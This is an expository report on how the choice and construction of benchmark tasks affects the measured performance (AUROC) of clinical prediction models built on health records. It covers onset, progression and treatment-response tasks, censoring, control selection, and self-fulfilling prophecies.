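Pollet and McDermott provide the strongest evidence that comparisons between models can be useful even when experts don't choose the tasks very carefully, despite what the EHRSHOT example might suggest. They had AI coding agents rebuild 12 methods from 2016 to 2025, with one agent for each method so that all would get about the same effort. They then trained every method on 40 tasks, ten clinical and ten random in each of two datasets. The datasets were MIMIC-IV, with 364,627 patients, 18% of whom spent time in intensive care, and NWICU, with 25,923 patients, 90% of whom did.

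The clinical tasks include predicting acute kidney injury in the two days after a patient's first day in intensive care, and death within 90 days of leaving hospital. The team kept a random task only if it had enough cases and not too much censoring, and they limited how often the same code or type of event could appear.

To compare rankings, they used a measure called agreement. Twelve methods make 66 pairs. For each pair, one can check which method has the higher mean AUROC in one setting, such as the clinical tasks in MIMIC-IV, and whether the same method is ahead in another setting. Agreement is the share of pairs for which it is, so unrelated rankings would agree about 50% of the time. The published mean scores give these results:

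| Settings compared | Pairs in the same order | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Random tasks in MIMIC-IV and in NWICU | 61 of 66 | 92% |
| Random and clinical tasks in MIMIC-IV | 60 of 66 | 91% |
| Clinical tasks in MIMIC-IV and in NWICU | 59 of 66 | 89% |
| Clinical tasks in MIMIC-IV, random tasks in NWICU | 57 of 66 | 86% |
| Random tasks in MIMIC-IV, clinical tasks in NWICU | 53 of 66 | 80% |
| Random and clinical tasks in NWICU | 50 of 66 | 76% |

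All six figures are higher than chance would explain. One method ranked first or nearly tied for first in every setting, and the same three always ranked lowest. Pollet and McDermott conclude that random tasks are a good first test of which methods tend to work better. Using random tasks this way would save experts a great deal of time.

But the three weak methods raise the overall agreement. Each does worse than all nine others in every setting, so 27 of the 66 pairs always agree. Among the nine better methods, agreement ranges from 58% to 89%, and the lowest figure again comes from comparing NWICU's random tasks with its clinical ones. RETAIN, a neural network from 2016, ranked third on the random tasks and ninth on the clinical ones, while a boosted-tree model that uses a small set of clinically chosen measurements rose from eighth to third. Some of these methods had very similar means,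 so small errors could have changed their order.

Agreement compares averages, which can hide many exceptions on individual tasks. The reversal rate measures how often, across all pairs of methods, the one with the lower mean in a setting does better on a single task. With 66 pairs and ten tasks, each setting has 660 comparisons.

| Setting | Reversals | Reversal rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
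| Clinical tasks, MIMIC-IV | 100 of 660 | 15.2% | 10.2–17.7% |
| Clinical tasks, NWICU | 110 of 660 | 16.7% | 10.9–19.7% |
| Random tasks, MIMIC-IV | 55 of 660 | 8.3% | 4.5–10.6% |
| Random tasks, NWICU | 72 of 660 | 10.9% | 7.7–15.5% |

MEDS-EIC-AR had a mean AUROC of 0.797 on NWICU's clinical tasks, compared with 0.759 for the boosted-tree model with clinically chosen measurements. Yet the boosted trees were better on four of the ten tasks: high white cell count, low sodium, low platelets and acute kidney injury. This looks like a pattern, since all four concern blood tests or kidney function. A hospital that wanted warnings about kidney injury would have chosen the worse model for that task if it had gone by the mean.

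BEHRT, the method that came last in every setting, had an AUROC of 0.42, worse than chance, for circulatory failure within eight hours in MIMIC-IV. But it came fifth for death within 90 days of leaving hospital, with 0.907 against 0.923 for the best method. BEHRT uses slowly changing information such as diagnoses rather than frequent measurements, so it makes sense that it did much better over a longer horizon.

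Some reversals are probably noise, especially since the clinical tasks tended to have fewer cases. The circulatory failure task had only 45. To test whether noise explains all the reversals, Pollet and McDermott looked at six clinical tasks that exist in both datasets. If it did, the MIMIC-IV ranking for low sodium would be no closer to the NWICU ranking for low sodium than to the one for readmission. The rankings for matching tasks were more alike, with a mean rank correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.44 for mismatched pairs of the same six tasks. But the mean over all 394 mismatched pairs in the study was 0.55, and the difference from 0.60 could have been due to chance. So there is only limited evidence that particular methods suit particular diseases.

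The study has several other limits, most of which its authors point out. Both datasets consist of coded hospital records, and a set of ten tasks is small. Some clinical tasks differ between the datasets because NWICU lacks the necessary information. The rebuilt methods may differ from the originals, and the team did not repeat the training to measure how much the results vary. They also relied mainly on AUROC. They consider the findings across datasets preliminary and still regard clinical tasks as essential for deciding whether to use a model for a specific purpose.

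The choice of tasks also affects how high the scores are, which a ranking doesn't show. The average AUROC of all 12 methods in MIMIC-IV was 0.89 on the random tasks and 0.77 on the clinical ones. In NWICU it was 0.76 and 0.71. Even if both sets of tasks produced the same ranking, a developer who reported only the random ones would make the models look much better at prediction.

These findings are compatible with the EHRSHOT example. An average ranking is stable when one method is better than another by a wide margin or on nearly all tasks. But CLMBR's overall lead over logistic regression is only 0.7 points, and the difference on single tasks ranges from −20.1 to +14.7, so a small change in the mix of tasks can reverse the order. A varied suite, even a random one, can therefore help identify generally strong methods, but a claim that a model is the best choice for cancer or coeliac disease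 needs results from tasks on that disease.

### Publishing the list before testing

Whichever approach developers take, they can influence the result by changing the task list after seeing the scores. Suppose a team tests CLMBR on the nine EHRSHOT tasks and then decides to remove outcomes that are too rare. If they require at least 1% of the labels to be positive, all nine tasks stay and CLMBR leads by 0.7 points. A minimum of 2% removes only coeliac disease and increases the lead to 3.3 points. A minimum of 3% also removes lupus and increases the lead to 4.4 points. Each rule would look reasonable in a paper, and readers couldn't tell that the team had compared them.

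The solution is to publish the rules before computing any test scores. Four things are especially useful:

- The full list of candidates, such as every ICD-10 category in the data or every task that the clinicians proposed.
- The rules for excluding a task. These can depend on the number of cases, the amount of censoring or the quality of the labels, but never on how well a model did.
- For random tasks, the program that draws them and its starting number (the seed), so that nobody can keep drawing until the result looks good.
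- The way in which the team will average the tasks, including the weight of each task family.

After testing, the team can report the score for every task and how many tasks each rule removed. If the task list has to change later, as Apollo's did, they can publish results for both versions.

Pollet and McDermott do part of this. They state their minimum numbers of cases, list all 40 tasks and give the AUROC of every method on each one, so others can recalculate the rankings without the weakest methods. But they drew only one set of random tasks from each dataset, and suggest that future studies draw several and check whether the conclusions stay the same.

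Publishing the task list in advance doesn't make the choice of candidate tasks fair. Developers who know their model is good at predicting new diagnoses can announce a suite of 1,000 tasks of that kind and follow their plan exactly. But readers can see from the list which kind of task was chosen, and can limit their conclusions to that kind.

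## Building disease-onset and disease-progression tasks

After choosing an outcome, developers must turn it into labels, and how they do this can change the AUROC even if the model stays the same. For example, we can build a task of predicting type 2 diabetes within three years for 10,000 invented adults. We randomly choose one office visit from 2019 for each adult and make the prediction at the end of that visit.

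| Step | Patients removed | Patients left |
|---|---|---|
| Adults with an office visit in 2019 | | 10,000 |
| Remove people with visits on fewer than two dates in the past two years | 1,500 | 8,500 |
| Remove people who already have diabetes | 1,100 | 7,400 |
| Remove people diagnosed in the first three months | 40 | 7,360 |

Three years after the visit, the remaining 7,360 fall into four groups:

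| Outcome | Patients | Label |
|---|---|---|
| First diabetes diagnosis | 360 | Yes |
| Three years of records without diabetes | 5,600 | No |
| Died without a diabetes diagnosis | 200 | No |
| Left the hospital system without a diabetes diagnosis | 1,200 | Unknown, so left out |

That gives 6,160 labelled patients, 5.8% of whom develop diabetes. Let's assume that a model has an AUROC of 0.75 on this task.

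### Choosing the prediction time

The prediction time should be a moment when someone could use the prediction, such as the end of a visit or a hospital discharge. It can also be the same date for everyone. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) used 1 July 2020 in one test of Delphi, the model whose protocol ReClaim's developers followed.

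If the prediction time is slightly too late, the input can include the visit at which the doctor made the diagnosis, which raises the AUROC. This happens easily when a record has dates but no hours. If the prediction time is too early, the input leaves out information that a doctor would have had, such as that day's test results, and the AUROC falls.

Developers also have to decide how many prediction times each patient gets. With one prediction per visit, a person who sees a doctor 40 times counts 40 times, so the AUROC mostly reflects performance on frequent visitors. The invented task avoids this by using one visit per person.

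### Requiring enough earlier history

If a task doesn't require patients to have a minimum amount of recorded history, an old disease can look new. Someone who has had diabetes for ten years and changes hospitals will get a "first" diabetes code at the new one. If the new record already lists metformin, a common diabetes drug, the case is very easy to predict, which raises the AUROC. Patients with almost empty records lower it, because the model has little information to rank them by.

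Insurance claims have the same problem. Ma and colleagues point out that their data cover periods of enrolment rather than whole lives, so one person may appear as several people. They required at least 180 days of enrolment. For their main test, they also required an entry at least a year before the diagnosis, which removed many people who had just joined.

A long minimum history favours people who see doctors regularly and stay with one provider, so the result may not apply to a new patient.

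### Removing patients who already have the disease

Doctors enter the code for a chronic disease again and again. If a task counts each of these codes as an outcome, a model can score well by repeating what is already in the record.

*Foundation Models for Clinical Records at Health System Scale* (Rajamohan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) studied this with records of 1.29 million patients from NYU Langone Health in New York, using 70% of the patients for training. The model takes a patient's history and the date of the next visit, and estimates the probability that each of 42,337 tokens will appear at that visit.

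The team introduced the on-time rate, which covers patients who develop a disease and whom the model correctly flags at some point. It is the share of these patients whom the model flags by the time of their first recorded diagnosis. If a model flags 100 such patients but only 30 of them on time, the rate is 30%, and the other 70 flags only repeat a known diagnosis.

They then trained versions of the model that gave repeated codes less weight. If a code has already appeared c times in a patient's history, its weight is

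weight = δᶜ, but never less than a fixed minimum

With δ = 0.5, a code that has appeared twice before has a quarter of the weight of a new one. With δ = 1, all codes count equally. Rajamohan and colleagues tested this on dementia and pancreatic cancer. Lower values of δ generally raised the on-time rate but reduced overall precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of cases that the model flags). For dementia, the on-time rate was highest at δ = 0.25. A developer who looked only at precision and recall would have picked a model worse at giving early warnings.

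The same group repeated the experiment on more diseases in *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* (Gao, Rajamohan and colleagues, 2026). As δ decreased from 1 to 0.25, the on-time rate for heart attacks nearly doubled, while PR-AUC over all visits tended to fall.

Both studies show that repeated codes can make a model look better than it is, but neither gives the AUROC of one model with and without them. We can estimate the possible size from the invented task. AUROC is a share of correctly ordered pairs, so when we add a second group of "yes" patients, the new AUROC is the average of the two groups' AUROCs, weighted by their size. Suppose we keep the 1,100 people who already have diabetes, all of them get another diabetes code within three years, and the model ranks each above 99% of the "no" patients. Then

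AUROC = (360 × 0.75 + 1,100 × 0.99) / 1,460 = 0.93

The model is no better at predicting new diabetes than before.

For their main tests, Rajamohan and colleagues excluded anyone who already had a code for the disease or was diagnosed within a year of the prediction time. On these stricter tasks, their model had an AUROC of 0.814 for dementia within two years and 0.724 for knee arthritis. Reducing the weight of repeated codes in training (δ = 0.5) helped only a little here. In Gao and colleagues' tests on seven diseases, it raised the mean AUROC from 0.772 to 0.780 at two years and from 0.751 to 0.752 at five.

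### Defining the outcome

The simplest way to define a new case is by a single diagnosis code, but a doctor may enter a diabetes code when ordering a test to rule diabetes out. Patients wrongly counted as cases this way resemble patients without the disease, so they usually lower the AUROC.

The stricter definition that Pang and colleagues used for *FoMoH* makes the cases more reliable, but it can also lead developers to count existing cases as new. Two high haemoglobin A1c results (at least 6.5%) can confirm a diabetes code only if they are at least a week older than the code. If developers checked only for earlier codes, someone with two high results in 2018 and a first diabetes code in 2020 would enter a 2019 task as a new case, and the model would receive the results that confirm the disease. Developers can prevent this by using the same evidence to exclude existing cases as they use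 to find new ones. In the invented task, checking only for codes would miss 200 of the 1,100 people with existing diabetes, who have only a drug or a high result on record.

Shmatko and colleagues found that haemoglobin A1c alone predicted diabetes better than Delphi, which doesn't use laboratory results. Some people with high values probably already had undiagnosed diabetes. Finding them is useful, but it means detecting existing disease rather than predicting its onset.

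The date assigned to an outcome can also affect how hard it is to predict. Pang and colleagues date a lupus case from the first suggestive symptom or lupus drug, if a diagnosis follows within 90 days. If they had used the diagnosis date, those symptoms and drugs could have been part of the model's input and made the task easier.

Task names can also be misleading. Rajamohan and colleagues' definition of dementia includes the code for mild cognitive impairment, which doesn't always lead to dementia. Their 0.814 therefore applies to a broader group than people with dementia.

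### Setting a gap and a horizon

A doctor who suspects diabetes orders a blood test and enters the diagnosis when the result arrives. If the prediction time falls between the order and the diagnosis, the order alone strongly predicts it. For pancreatic cancer, the same is true of an abdominal scan. Such cases raise the AUROC, but the predictions have little value because the doctor is already investigating.

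Drug researchers call a similar problem protopathic bias. *Medication safety research by observational study design* describes it as early symptoms of an outcome leading to the exposure under study. In a prediction task, the "exposure" can be a test, a referral or a drug.

A common remedy is to withhold data from a period just before the diagnosis, called a gap. *SAVEHR* (2019), which presents a model for predicting chronic diseases, leaves out the three months before the diagnosis because doctors may already have ordered tests by then. Rajamohan and colleagues left out a full year.

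ReClaim's results show how much the gap can matter. Ma and colleagues varied the minimum time between the prediction and the diagnosis:

| Minimum time before diagnosis | Mean AUROC | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 80.99% | |
| 6 months | 77.30% | −3.69 points |
| 12 months | 75.57% | −1.73 points |
| 60 months | 61.08% | −14.49 points |

The 12-month figure is ReClaim's main result. A one-month gap would have raised it by 5.4 points, nearly as much as ReClaim's 6.2-point lead over Delphi. Two models' scores are therefore hard to compare unless both tests used the same gap.

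The fall from one month to six months is what we would expect if tests and referrals made diagnoses easier to predict, but it isn't proof, because symptoms also become more frequent as a disease develops. Recent insurance-plan members who already had the disease may also have raised the one-month figure. Researchers could separate these explanations by keeping the prediction time fixed and removing only the orders for tests used to diagnose the disease.

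The five-year figure is only 11 points above chance. ReClaim may still be useful for some diseases at five years, but its main result is weak evidence of how well it predicts that far ahead. The figure also comes from an unusual group of patients, because the average record in the data covers 45 months and only people with much longer records could be included in this test.

Delphi's mean AUROC fell more slowly, from 0.76 with no gap to 0.70 with a ten-year gap. However, Shmatko and colleagues used different diseases and age groups, and their data came from UK Biobank, a study of about half a million British volunteers. We therefore can't tell from this comparison which model is better at long-range prediction.

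A longer gap is not always better, because it removes cases that a doctor might still have caught early, and nobody can identify those patients at prediction time. In the invented task, a real warning system would also have to score the 40 people diagnosed in the first three months. If the model ranks each of them above 95% of the "no" patients, including them raises the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.77. Developers can report the AUROC both with and without them.

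The horizon sets when the outcome window ends. Ma and colleagues' disease tasks have no horizon, so a diagnosis counts however long after the gap it comes. Lengthening a horizon adds later cases, which are usually harder to predict. When Gao and colleagues extended the horizon for dementia from two to five years, AUROC fell from 0.789 to 0.773, but PR-AUC rose from 0.037 to 0.108, mainly because more patients had the outcome.

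A patient's risk of developing a disease within five years can't be lower than their risk within four. Gao and colleagues used their model to predict risk at one, two, three, four and five years, and in 53% to 80% of predictions, depending on the disease, the score fell at least once as the horizon grew. These scores can still rank patients at a single horizon, but a doctor shouldn't read them as probabilities.

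### Patients who leave and patients who die

In the invented task, 1,200 people left the hospital system before the three years were over. Excluding them is simple, and Pang and colleagues do this for readmission by requiring 30 days of follow-up after discharge. This works well if the people who leave are similar to those who stay.

Some developers label these patients "no" instead. If the patients develop diabetes at the same rate as everyone else, about 70 of the 1,200 have the wrong label. Those 70 would make up only 1% of the "no" group, so the AUROC would fall only slightly, from 0.750 to about 0.748. The observed risk would fall more, from 5.8% to 4.9%, so a model trained on these labels would underestimate the risk.

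The effect on AUROC can be much larger if leaving is predictable. For example, if people with few visits are more likely to leave, a model could achieve a higher AUROC by giving them low scores, even if they later develop diabetes elsewhere.

Missing records can cause a similar problem for people who never leave. UK Biobank combines sources such as hospital records and volunteers' own reports, and not every source is available for every person. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, Delphi's predicted rates were on average ten times higher for people who had other hospital records. Some of this difference reflects real illness, but Shmatko and colleagues conclude that some of it comes from how the data were collected.

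Time-to-event methods use the information from patients who leave. *One Loss to Rule Them All* (Jing, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2026) pretrained a model called ORA this way. For each code, the model divides the future into periods and estimates the probability that the code will next appear in each one. Suppose it estimates a 2% probability for diabetes in each of the next three years. If a patient is diagnosed in the second year, training raises the 2% for that year. If a patient leaves at the end of the first year, training raises the 98% probability of no diabetes up to that point, without assuming anything about what happened afterwards. The method still assumes that, among patients with the same record, leaving is unrelated to risk.

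Death is different, because we know that a person who died without diabetes will never be diagnosed with it. Labelling these people "no" is correct if the question is who will get a diagnosis. Some developers drop them, which often raises the AUROC, since many were old or ill and had high predicted risks. In the invented task, we can pair each future diabetes patient with each of the 200 people who die. If the model gives the diabetes patient the higher risk in only 45% of these pairs, dropping the deaths raises the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.76. But a doctor using the model can't leave out patients who are going to die, so the lower figure is more realistic.

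A model can also take death into account when it estimates risk. Delphi gives every disease, and death, its own rate. If diabetes has a yearly rate d and death a yearly rate m, and both stay constant, the probability of a diabetes diagnosis within t years is

risk = d / (d + m) × (1 − e^(−(d + m)t))

With a yearly diabetes rate of d = 0.03 and a yearly death rate of m = 0.01, the three-year risk of developing diabetes is 8.5%. For a very frail patient with the same diabetes rate but m = 0.30, the risk is 5.7%, because many such patients die before they develop diabetes. Competing deaths may also be one reason why ReClaim does worse for the oldest patients. Its mean AUROC is 77.6% for people in their fifties but 66.3% for people in their nineties.

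### Choosing the comparison patients

The invented task starts with a group of patients and follows all of them. Many developers instead start with people who got the disease (cases) and then look for people who didn't (controls). This is convenient for rare diseases, but it is easy to choose controls who differ too much from the cases.

Age is the most obvious difference. Suppose 60 of 1,000 people in their sixties develop a disease, as do 10 of 1,000 people in their thirties. A model that uses only age group has an AUROC of 0.69 across all 2,000 people. Within each group, its AUROC is 0.50 because it gives everyone the same score. Gao and colleagues found a smaller effect of this kind in real data. Their model's AUROC for heart failure within two years was 0.857 among all patients and 0.810 among those aged 45 or over.

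The Delphi protocol removes most of the effect of age by comparing cases only with controls of the same sex and a similar age. It follows the steps already described for ReClaim, with some differences in detail. Shmatko and colleagues take people who get the disease between the ages of 50 and 80 and group them into five-year bands by age at diagnosis. They exclude bands with two or fewer cases from the average, and use a gap in only some of their tests. Ma and colleagues use ten-year bands from age 20 to 100. Age can still help a little within a band, since a 59-year-old usually has a higher risk than a 50-year-old. Averaging over the bands gives a band with few cases as much influence as one with thousands, which makes the result less stable for rare diseases.

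ReClaim's rule that controls must never have the disease code, even years later, probably raises the AUROC. The invented woman from the start of the report, who was diagnosed in 2021, would be a "no" in a three-year task that starts in May 2017, but in ReClaim's test she could only be a case. Leaving such people out makes the controls healthier than the patients a doctor would see, some of whom will develop the disease after the horizon.

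Controls of the same age as cases can still bias the evaluation if their prediction times come from a different part of the record. In *SAVEHR*, the reference date for a case is the first of three visits that establish the disease, but for a control it is the last visit on record. Controls may therefore have longer histories and more recent data. A model could achieve a higher AUROC by using the length of the record, or a test that became common only recently, to tell the groups apart, without using any information about the disease.

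Pang and colleagues' schizophrenia task has a similar weakness. It includes 636 people who progressed from another psychotic disorder to schizophrenia and 2,634 who did not. The prediction time is 90 days before the schizophrenia diagnosis for the first group, but 90 days before the end of the record for the second. A diagnosis often comes during a period of frequent psychiatric visits, while a record may end after a period with few visits. The model might therefore partly detect a current crisis rather than predict who will develop schizophrenia.

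*Temporal bias in case-control design* describes the general problem that researchers who choose data by counting back from the outcome give too much weight to whatever happens shortly before it. The paper links this bias to exaggerated effects and failed replications in medical research. How much the bias changes the AUROC in *SAVEHR* or the schizophrenia task is unknown, but researchers could find out by testing the same models at randomly chosen visits.

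ReClaim's version of the Delphi protocol avoids part of this problem. Ma and colleagues pick an entry in a control's record and then go back by the same minimum time as for a case, so both have at least one later entry. But that entry is always a new diagnosis for a case and can be routine for a control.

Using one date for everyone removes the difference completely. In their test with the 2020 date, Shmatko and colleagues skipped the first year after that date and counted diagnoses in the second. Delphi's mean AUROC was 0.69, compared with 0.76 in the age-matched test without a gap. The one-year gap probably explains much of the lower score, so we can't attribute all of it to the choice of controls.

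### Progression tasks

A progression task includes only people already diagnosed with the disease, whom an onset task would exclude. The model has to predict who will get worse. The table compares the diabetes task with an invented task on 1,000 people with severe chronic kidney disease.

| | Onset task | Progression task |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible patients | Adults without diabetes | Adults with severe kidney disease who have never had dialysis or a transplant |
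| Prediction time | End of a random office visit | First laboratory result that shows severe disease |
| Endpoint within three years | First diabetes diagnosis | Start of long-term dialysis |
| Reached the endpoint | 360 | 150 |
| Died first | 200 | 250 |
| Neither | 5,600 | 450 |
| Left, so unknown | 1,200 | 150 |

Developers need to choose the prediction time more carefully in a progression task than in an onset task. If they used any visit after the first diagnosis of kidney disease, the group would include both people with mild disease and people close to dialysis. A model could then get a high AUROC from kidney function alone, just as it can from age alone in a group of mixed ages. Starting everyone at the same stage makes the task harder, but more useful for a doctor who already knows the stage.

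Deaths also affect the AUROC much more in the kidney task than in the diabetes task, because more people die than start dialysis. Suppose the AUROC is 0.75 with deaths labelled "no", and in 60% of pairs the model ranks a future dialysis patient above someone who dies. Dropping the deaths would raise the AUROC to 0.83.

The endpoint itself is often harder to define than a first diagnosis:

- Death seems clear, but some hospital records contain only deaths in hospital. The task also needs a gap, because the last entries before a death often make it obvious. Delphi's AUROC for death was 0.97 in the test without a gap, where its input could include a severe illness from shortly before.
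- Metastasis, the spread of a cancer to other parts of the body, enters the record only when someone finds it. Patients who have more scans may get the code earlier. Developers also have to exclude people whose cancer had already spread at the prediction time.
- Dialysis has procedure codes, but hospitals also use it for a few days after sudden kidney failure. A task on chronic disease should therefore require repeated treatment, for example over three months. Some patients decide against dialysis, so the label partly depends on their choice.

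Developers sometimes combine endpoints to get more cases. If the kidney task counted either dialysis or death, it would have 400 cases instead of 150. But 250 of these would be deaths, so a model could get a good AUROC mainly by predicting who will die. A clinic planning its dialysis places would need the result for dialysis alone.

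## Building treatment-response and adverse-event tasks

Treatment tasks cover people who start a particular drug or other therapy. In a response task, the model predicts who will do well afterwards, and in an adverse-event task, it predicts who will suffer a particular harm. For example, a response task could include the invented woman from the start of the report, whose doctor ordered lisinopril for high blood pressure on 12 March 2016.

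- Eligible patients: adults with high blood pressure and a first order for lisinopril, after at least a year of records without it.
- Prediction time: just before the first dose.
- Endpoint: a heart attack, a stroke or death. Patients who avoid all three count as responders.
- Horizon: three years.

### Starting at the first dose

The first dose is a sensible prediction time because the doctor is choosing a treatment at that point. But most records don't show when the patient took it. Hospital records give the date of the order and insurance claims give the date the pharmacy dispensed the drug, but some patients never take it.

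Requiring a year without lisinopril excludes long-term users who recently changed hospitals. Patients who can't tolerate a drug tend to stop early, so long-term users usually do better than people who are just starting it.

Developers should decide who is eligible using only what is known by the first dose. Suppose they instead include only people who took the drug for at least six months, to study those who really used it. Of 1,000 people who start the drug, 60 die in the first six months and another 140 die by the end of three years. If nobody stops for any other reason, the restricted group has 940 people, of whom 14.9% die, compared with 20% of everyone who started. If 20% of similar untreated people also die, the drug will seem to prevent about a quarter of deaths even though it has no effect. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias, because nobody in the restricted group could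 have died in the first six months.

The restriction also changes the AUROC. If the model ranks the early deaths above 95% of survivors and the later ones above 70%, the AUROC is 0.775 for everyone who starts the drug and 0.70 for the restricted group. A doctor can't use the 0.70 at the first dose, because nobody knows who will still be taking the drug in six months. Developers interested in long-term users can move the prediction time to six months after the first dose and include everyone still taking the drug.

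Such a restriction can still be useful as a secondary check. TrialTranslator is a system that repeats cancer trials using the records of ordinary patients. According to Clinical Research News' *AI Platform Aims to Translate Trial Results at the Point of Care* (2025), its developers tested whether their results changed when they included only patients who had received standard doses of chemotherapy. Doctors often reduce the dose when a patient becomes too ill, so using this restriction as the main rule would favour healthier patients.

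### What counts as a response

Few records state whether a drug worked, so developers have to use a stand-in.

| Stand-in for response | What it misses |
|---|---|
| Survival, or no major event such as a heart attack | Symptoms, and whether the patient would have done just as well without the drug |
| Reaching a target for blood pressure or a laboratory result | How far the patient was from the target, and anyone who doesn't return for a test |
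| No change of drug | Why the patient stayed on the drug or switched |
| Disappearance of a tumour | Whether the patient lives longer |

Different definitions of treatment response can give the same person different labels. Suppose a man's blood pressure reaches its target on lisinopril, but he develops a dry cough (a common side effect) and switches to losartan after four months. Three years later, he is alive and has had no heart attack or stroke. He is a responder if response means reaching the blood pressure target or surviving, but not if it means staying on the same drug.

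Defining response as reaching a target can make a task too easy. If a drug lowers everyone's blood pressure by 10 points and the target is below 140, a patient who starts at 145 counts as a responder and one who starts at 170 doesn't. A model could get a perfect AUROC from the starting value alone, although the drug had the same effect on everyone. Using the change in blood pressure as the outcome helps, but doctors often start treatment after an unusually high reading, and the next reading would probably have been lower even without the drug.

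Cancer researchers often measure the time until a patient starts another treatment. *An RNA-Based Survival Model Predicting Real-World Response to Trastuzumab Deruxtecan* does this for about 90 patients on a drug for breast and other cancers. A patient may change treatment because the tumour has grown or because of side effects. Someone too ill for further treatment may never start another drug, and will look like a success unless death also counts as a failure.

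For breast cancer treated with drugs before surgery, response can be measured by whether the tissue removed at surgery still contains invasive cancer. This outcome reflects the drug's effect more directly than survival does, but it exists only for patients who have surgery after drug treatment. *Transcriptome-informed multi-modal AI for predicting neoadjuvant therapy response from breast cancer biopsies* (2026) presents a model that predicts it from biopsies. For HER2-positive tumours, which have high levels of a protein that the drug trastuzumab targets, the model's AUROC was 0.669 across eight groups of patients (95% interval 0.576 to 0.763) and ranged from 0.540 to 0.825 in individual groups.

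### Doing well on a drug and benefiting from it

Even a perfect measure of how patients do on a drug doesn't tell us how much the drug helped them. The benefit is a difference between two risks:

benefit = risk of the outcome without treatment − risk with treatment

We can never observe the same patient's outcome both with and without treatment. Suppose half of the patients who take a drug are at high risk and half are at low risk, and a model labels every patient correctly. With treatment, 40% of the high-risk patients and 10% of the low-risk patients die. The table shows two possibilities for what would have happened without treatment.

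| | Deaths with treatment | Deaths without treatment, case A | Benefit, case A | Deaths without treatment, case B | Benefit, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 40% | 40% | None | 80% | 40 points |
| Low risk | 10% | 20% | 10 points | 10% | None |

Only low-risk patients benefit in case A, and only high-risk patients benefit in case B, so a doctor should make opposite decisions in the two cases.

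The AUROC can't help the doctor choose. Suppose each risk group has 100 treated patients, and 40 die in the high-risk group and 10 in the low-risk group. Pairing each of the 50 patients who die with each of the 150 who survive gives 7,500 pairs. In 40 × 90 = 3,600 pairs, the patient who dies is labeled high-risk and the survivor low-risk. In 40 × 60 + 10 × 90 = 3,300 pairs, both patients have the same label, so each pair counts as half. The AUROC is therefore (3,600 + 1,650) / 7,500 = 0.70. Because this calculation uses only treated patients, the result is the same in both cases, however many treated patients there are.

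Apollo's response tasks have this limit because they rank risk among people already receiving the treatment. For survival on trastuzumab, Apollo had an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.66 for age and sex alone. This is very good prediction, but part of it could come from the stage of the cancer. About 94% of women with small HER2-positive tumours that hadn't reached the lymph nodes were alive ten years after starting trastuzumab and chemotherapy. In advanced disease, OncoDaily's *Aumilto Silva* gives a median survival of 37.1 months for patients whose tumours had low activity of the HER2 gene.

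If a task includes equal numbers of people with early and advanced cancer, and 5% of the early group and 40% of the advanced group die within the horizon, stage alone gives an AUROC of 0.75. Doctors already know the stage, and they can't tell from it which patients would have died without trastuzumab.

Apollo's tasks on blood pressure drugs raise a similar question. The outcome is three years without a major cardiovascular event (usually a heart attack, a stroke or a death from heart disease). The AUROCs below come from Wizwand, the online index of benchmark results mentioned earlier, on its page *Treatment response prediction on MACE-Free Survival on Lisinopril for Hypertension (test)* and the matching pages for losartan, amlodipine and chlorthalidone.

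| Drug | Apollo | Age and sex |
|---|---|---|
| Losartan | 0.795 | 0.666 |
| Amlodipine | 0.792 | 0.634 |
| Lisinopril | 0.773 | 0.638 |
| Chlorthalidone | 0.697 | 0.641 |

Apollo predicts cardiovascular events clearly better than age and sex do. But a model that predicts heart attacks well in anyone with high blood pressure could do well on all four tasks without any information about how people respond to each drug. Researchers could check this by fitting a linear probe on people who take losartan and testing it on people who take amlodipine. If the AUROC hardly falls, the two tasks mostly measure the same skill, and including both adds little to a claim of breadth.

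A model can also take the treatment as an input. *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026) uses the term "medical world model" for models that estimate how a patient would do under alternative actions. *CoRe-WM* (2026) presents a model of this kind, which predicts from MRI scans and clinical data whether a breast tumour will disappear. Its developers tested how much the model relies on each input by shuffling it between patients:

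| Input shuffled | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.762 |
| Treatment, among patients with the same tumour subtype | 0.733 |
| Clinical profile, among patients with similar treatments | 0.648 |
| Both, among all patients | 0.595 |

The model depended much more on the patient's characteristics than on the treatment. The developers point out that some treatments were given mainly for certain subtypes, which limits what shuffling the treatments can reveal. The fall of 0.03 suggests that the model uses the treatment, but not that it estimates the treatment's effect correctly.

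### When accurate predictions cause harm

Suppose case B is true, and a hospital uses the model to decide who gets the drug. Its doctors see that 40% of high-risk patients die despite treatment, conclude that the drug doesn't work for them and stop prescribing it. The death rate in this group rises to 80%. Among 200 patients, half of them at high risk, 90 now die instead of 50.

The AUROC rises too. There are 90 × 110 = 9,900 pairs, and the new value is

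AUROC = (80 × 90 + ½ × (80 × 20 + 10 × 90)) / 9,900 = 0.85

If the hospital monitors only the AUROC, the model will seem to have improved from 0.70 to 0.85, even though its use has killed 40 people. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) addresses this kind of problem. Doctors withhold treatment because the model predicts a bad outcome, and the lack of treatment then makes the prediction come true.

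A calibration check would reveal a change at first, because the model predicts a 40% risk of death for a group in which 80% die. But if the hospital retrains the model on its new records, the predicted risk becomes 80% and the calibration looks perfect again. The new records also contain no treated high-risk patients, so researchers can no longer use them to learn that the drug would have helped.

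In case A, the same decision would do no harm. The high-risk patients would die at the same rate without the drug, they would avoid its side effects, and the AUROC would stay at 0.70. To tell the two cases apart before changing anyone's treatment, the hospital needs data on similar patients who didn't receive the drug.

### What randomised and emulated trials add

A randomised trial provides such data because it assigns treatments at random. Researchers can group the participants by predicted risk and compare deaths with and without the drug within each group. They would find a difference only among low-risk patients in case A, and only among high-risk patients in case B.

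An antidepressant trial shows how different the two questions can be. Researchers developed biological and behavioural markers from an earlier trial, then tested them in a new one, SMART-D, which randomly assigned people with untreated depression to sertraline or bupropion (Brain & Behavior Research Foundation, *Predictive Biomarkers Tested in Clinical Trial Corresponded With 66% Improvement*). The response rate was 71.4% or 65.4% among patients with favourable markers for one or both drugs, compared with 42.9% among those with favourable markers for neither (HMP Global Learning Network, *Biobehavioral Markers May Improve Antidepressant Response in Major Depressive Disorder*).

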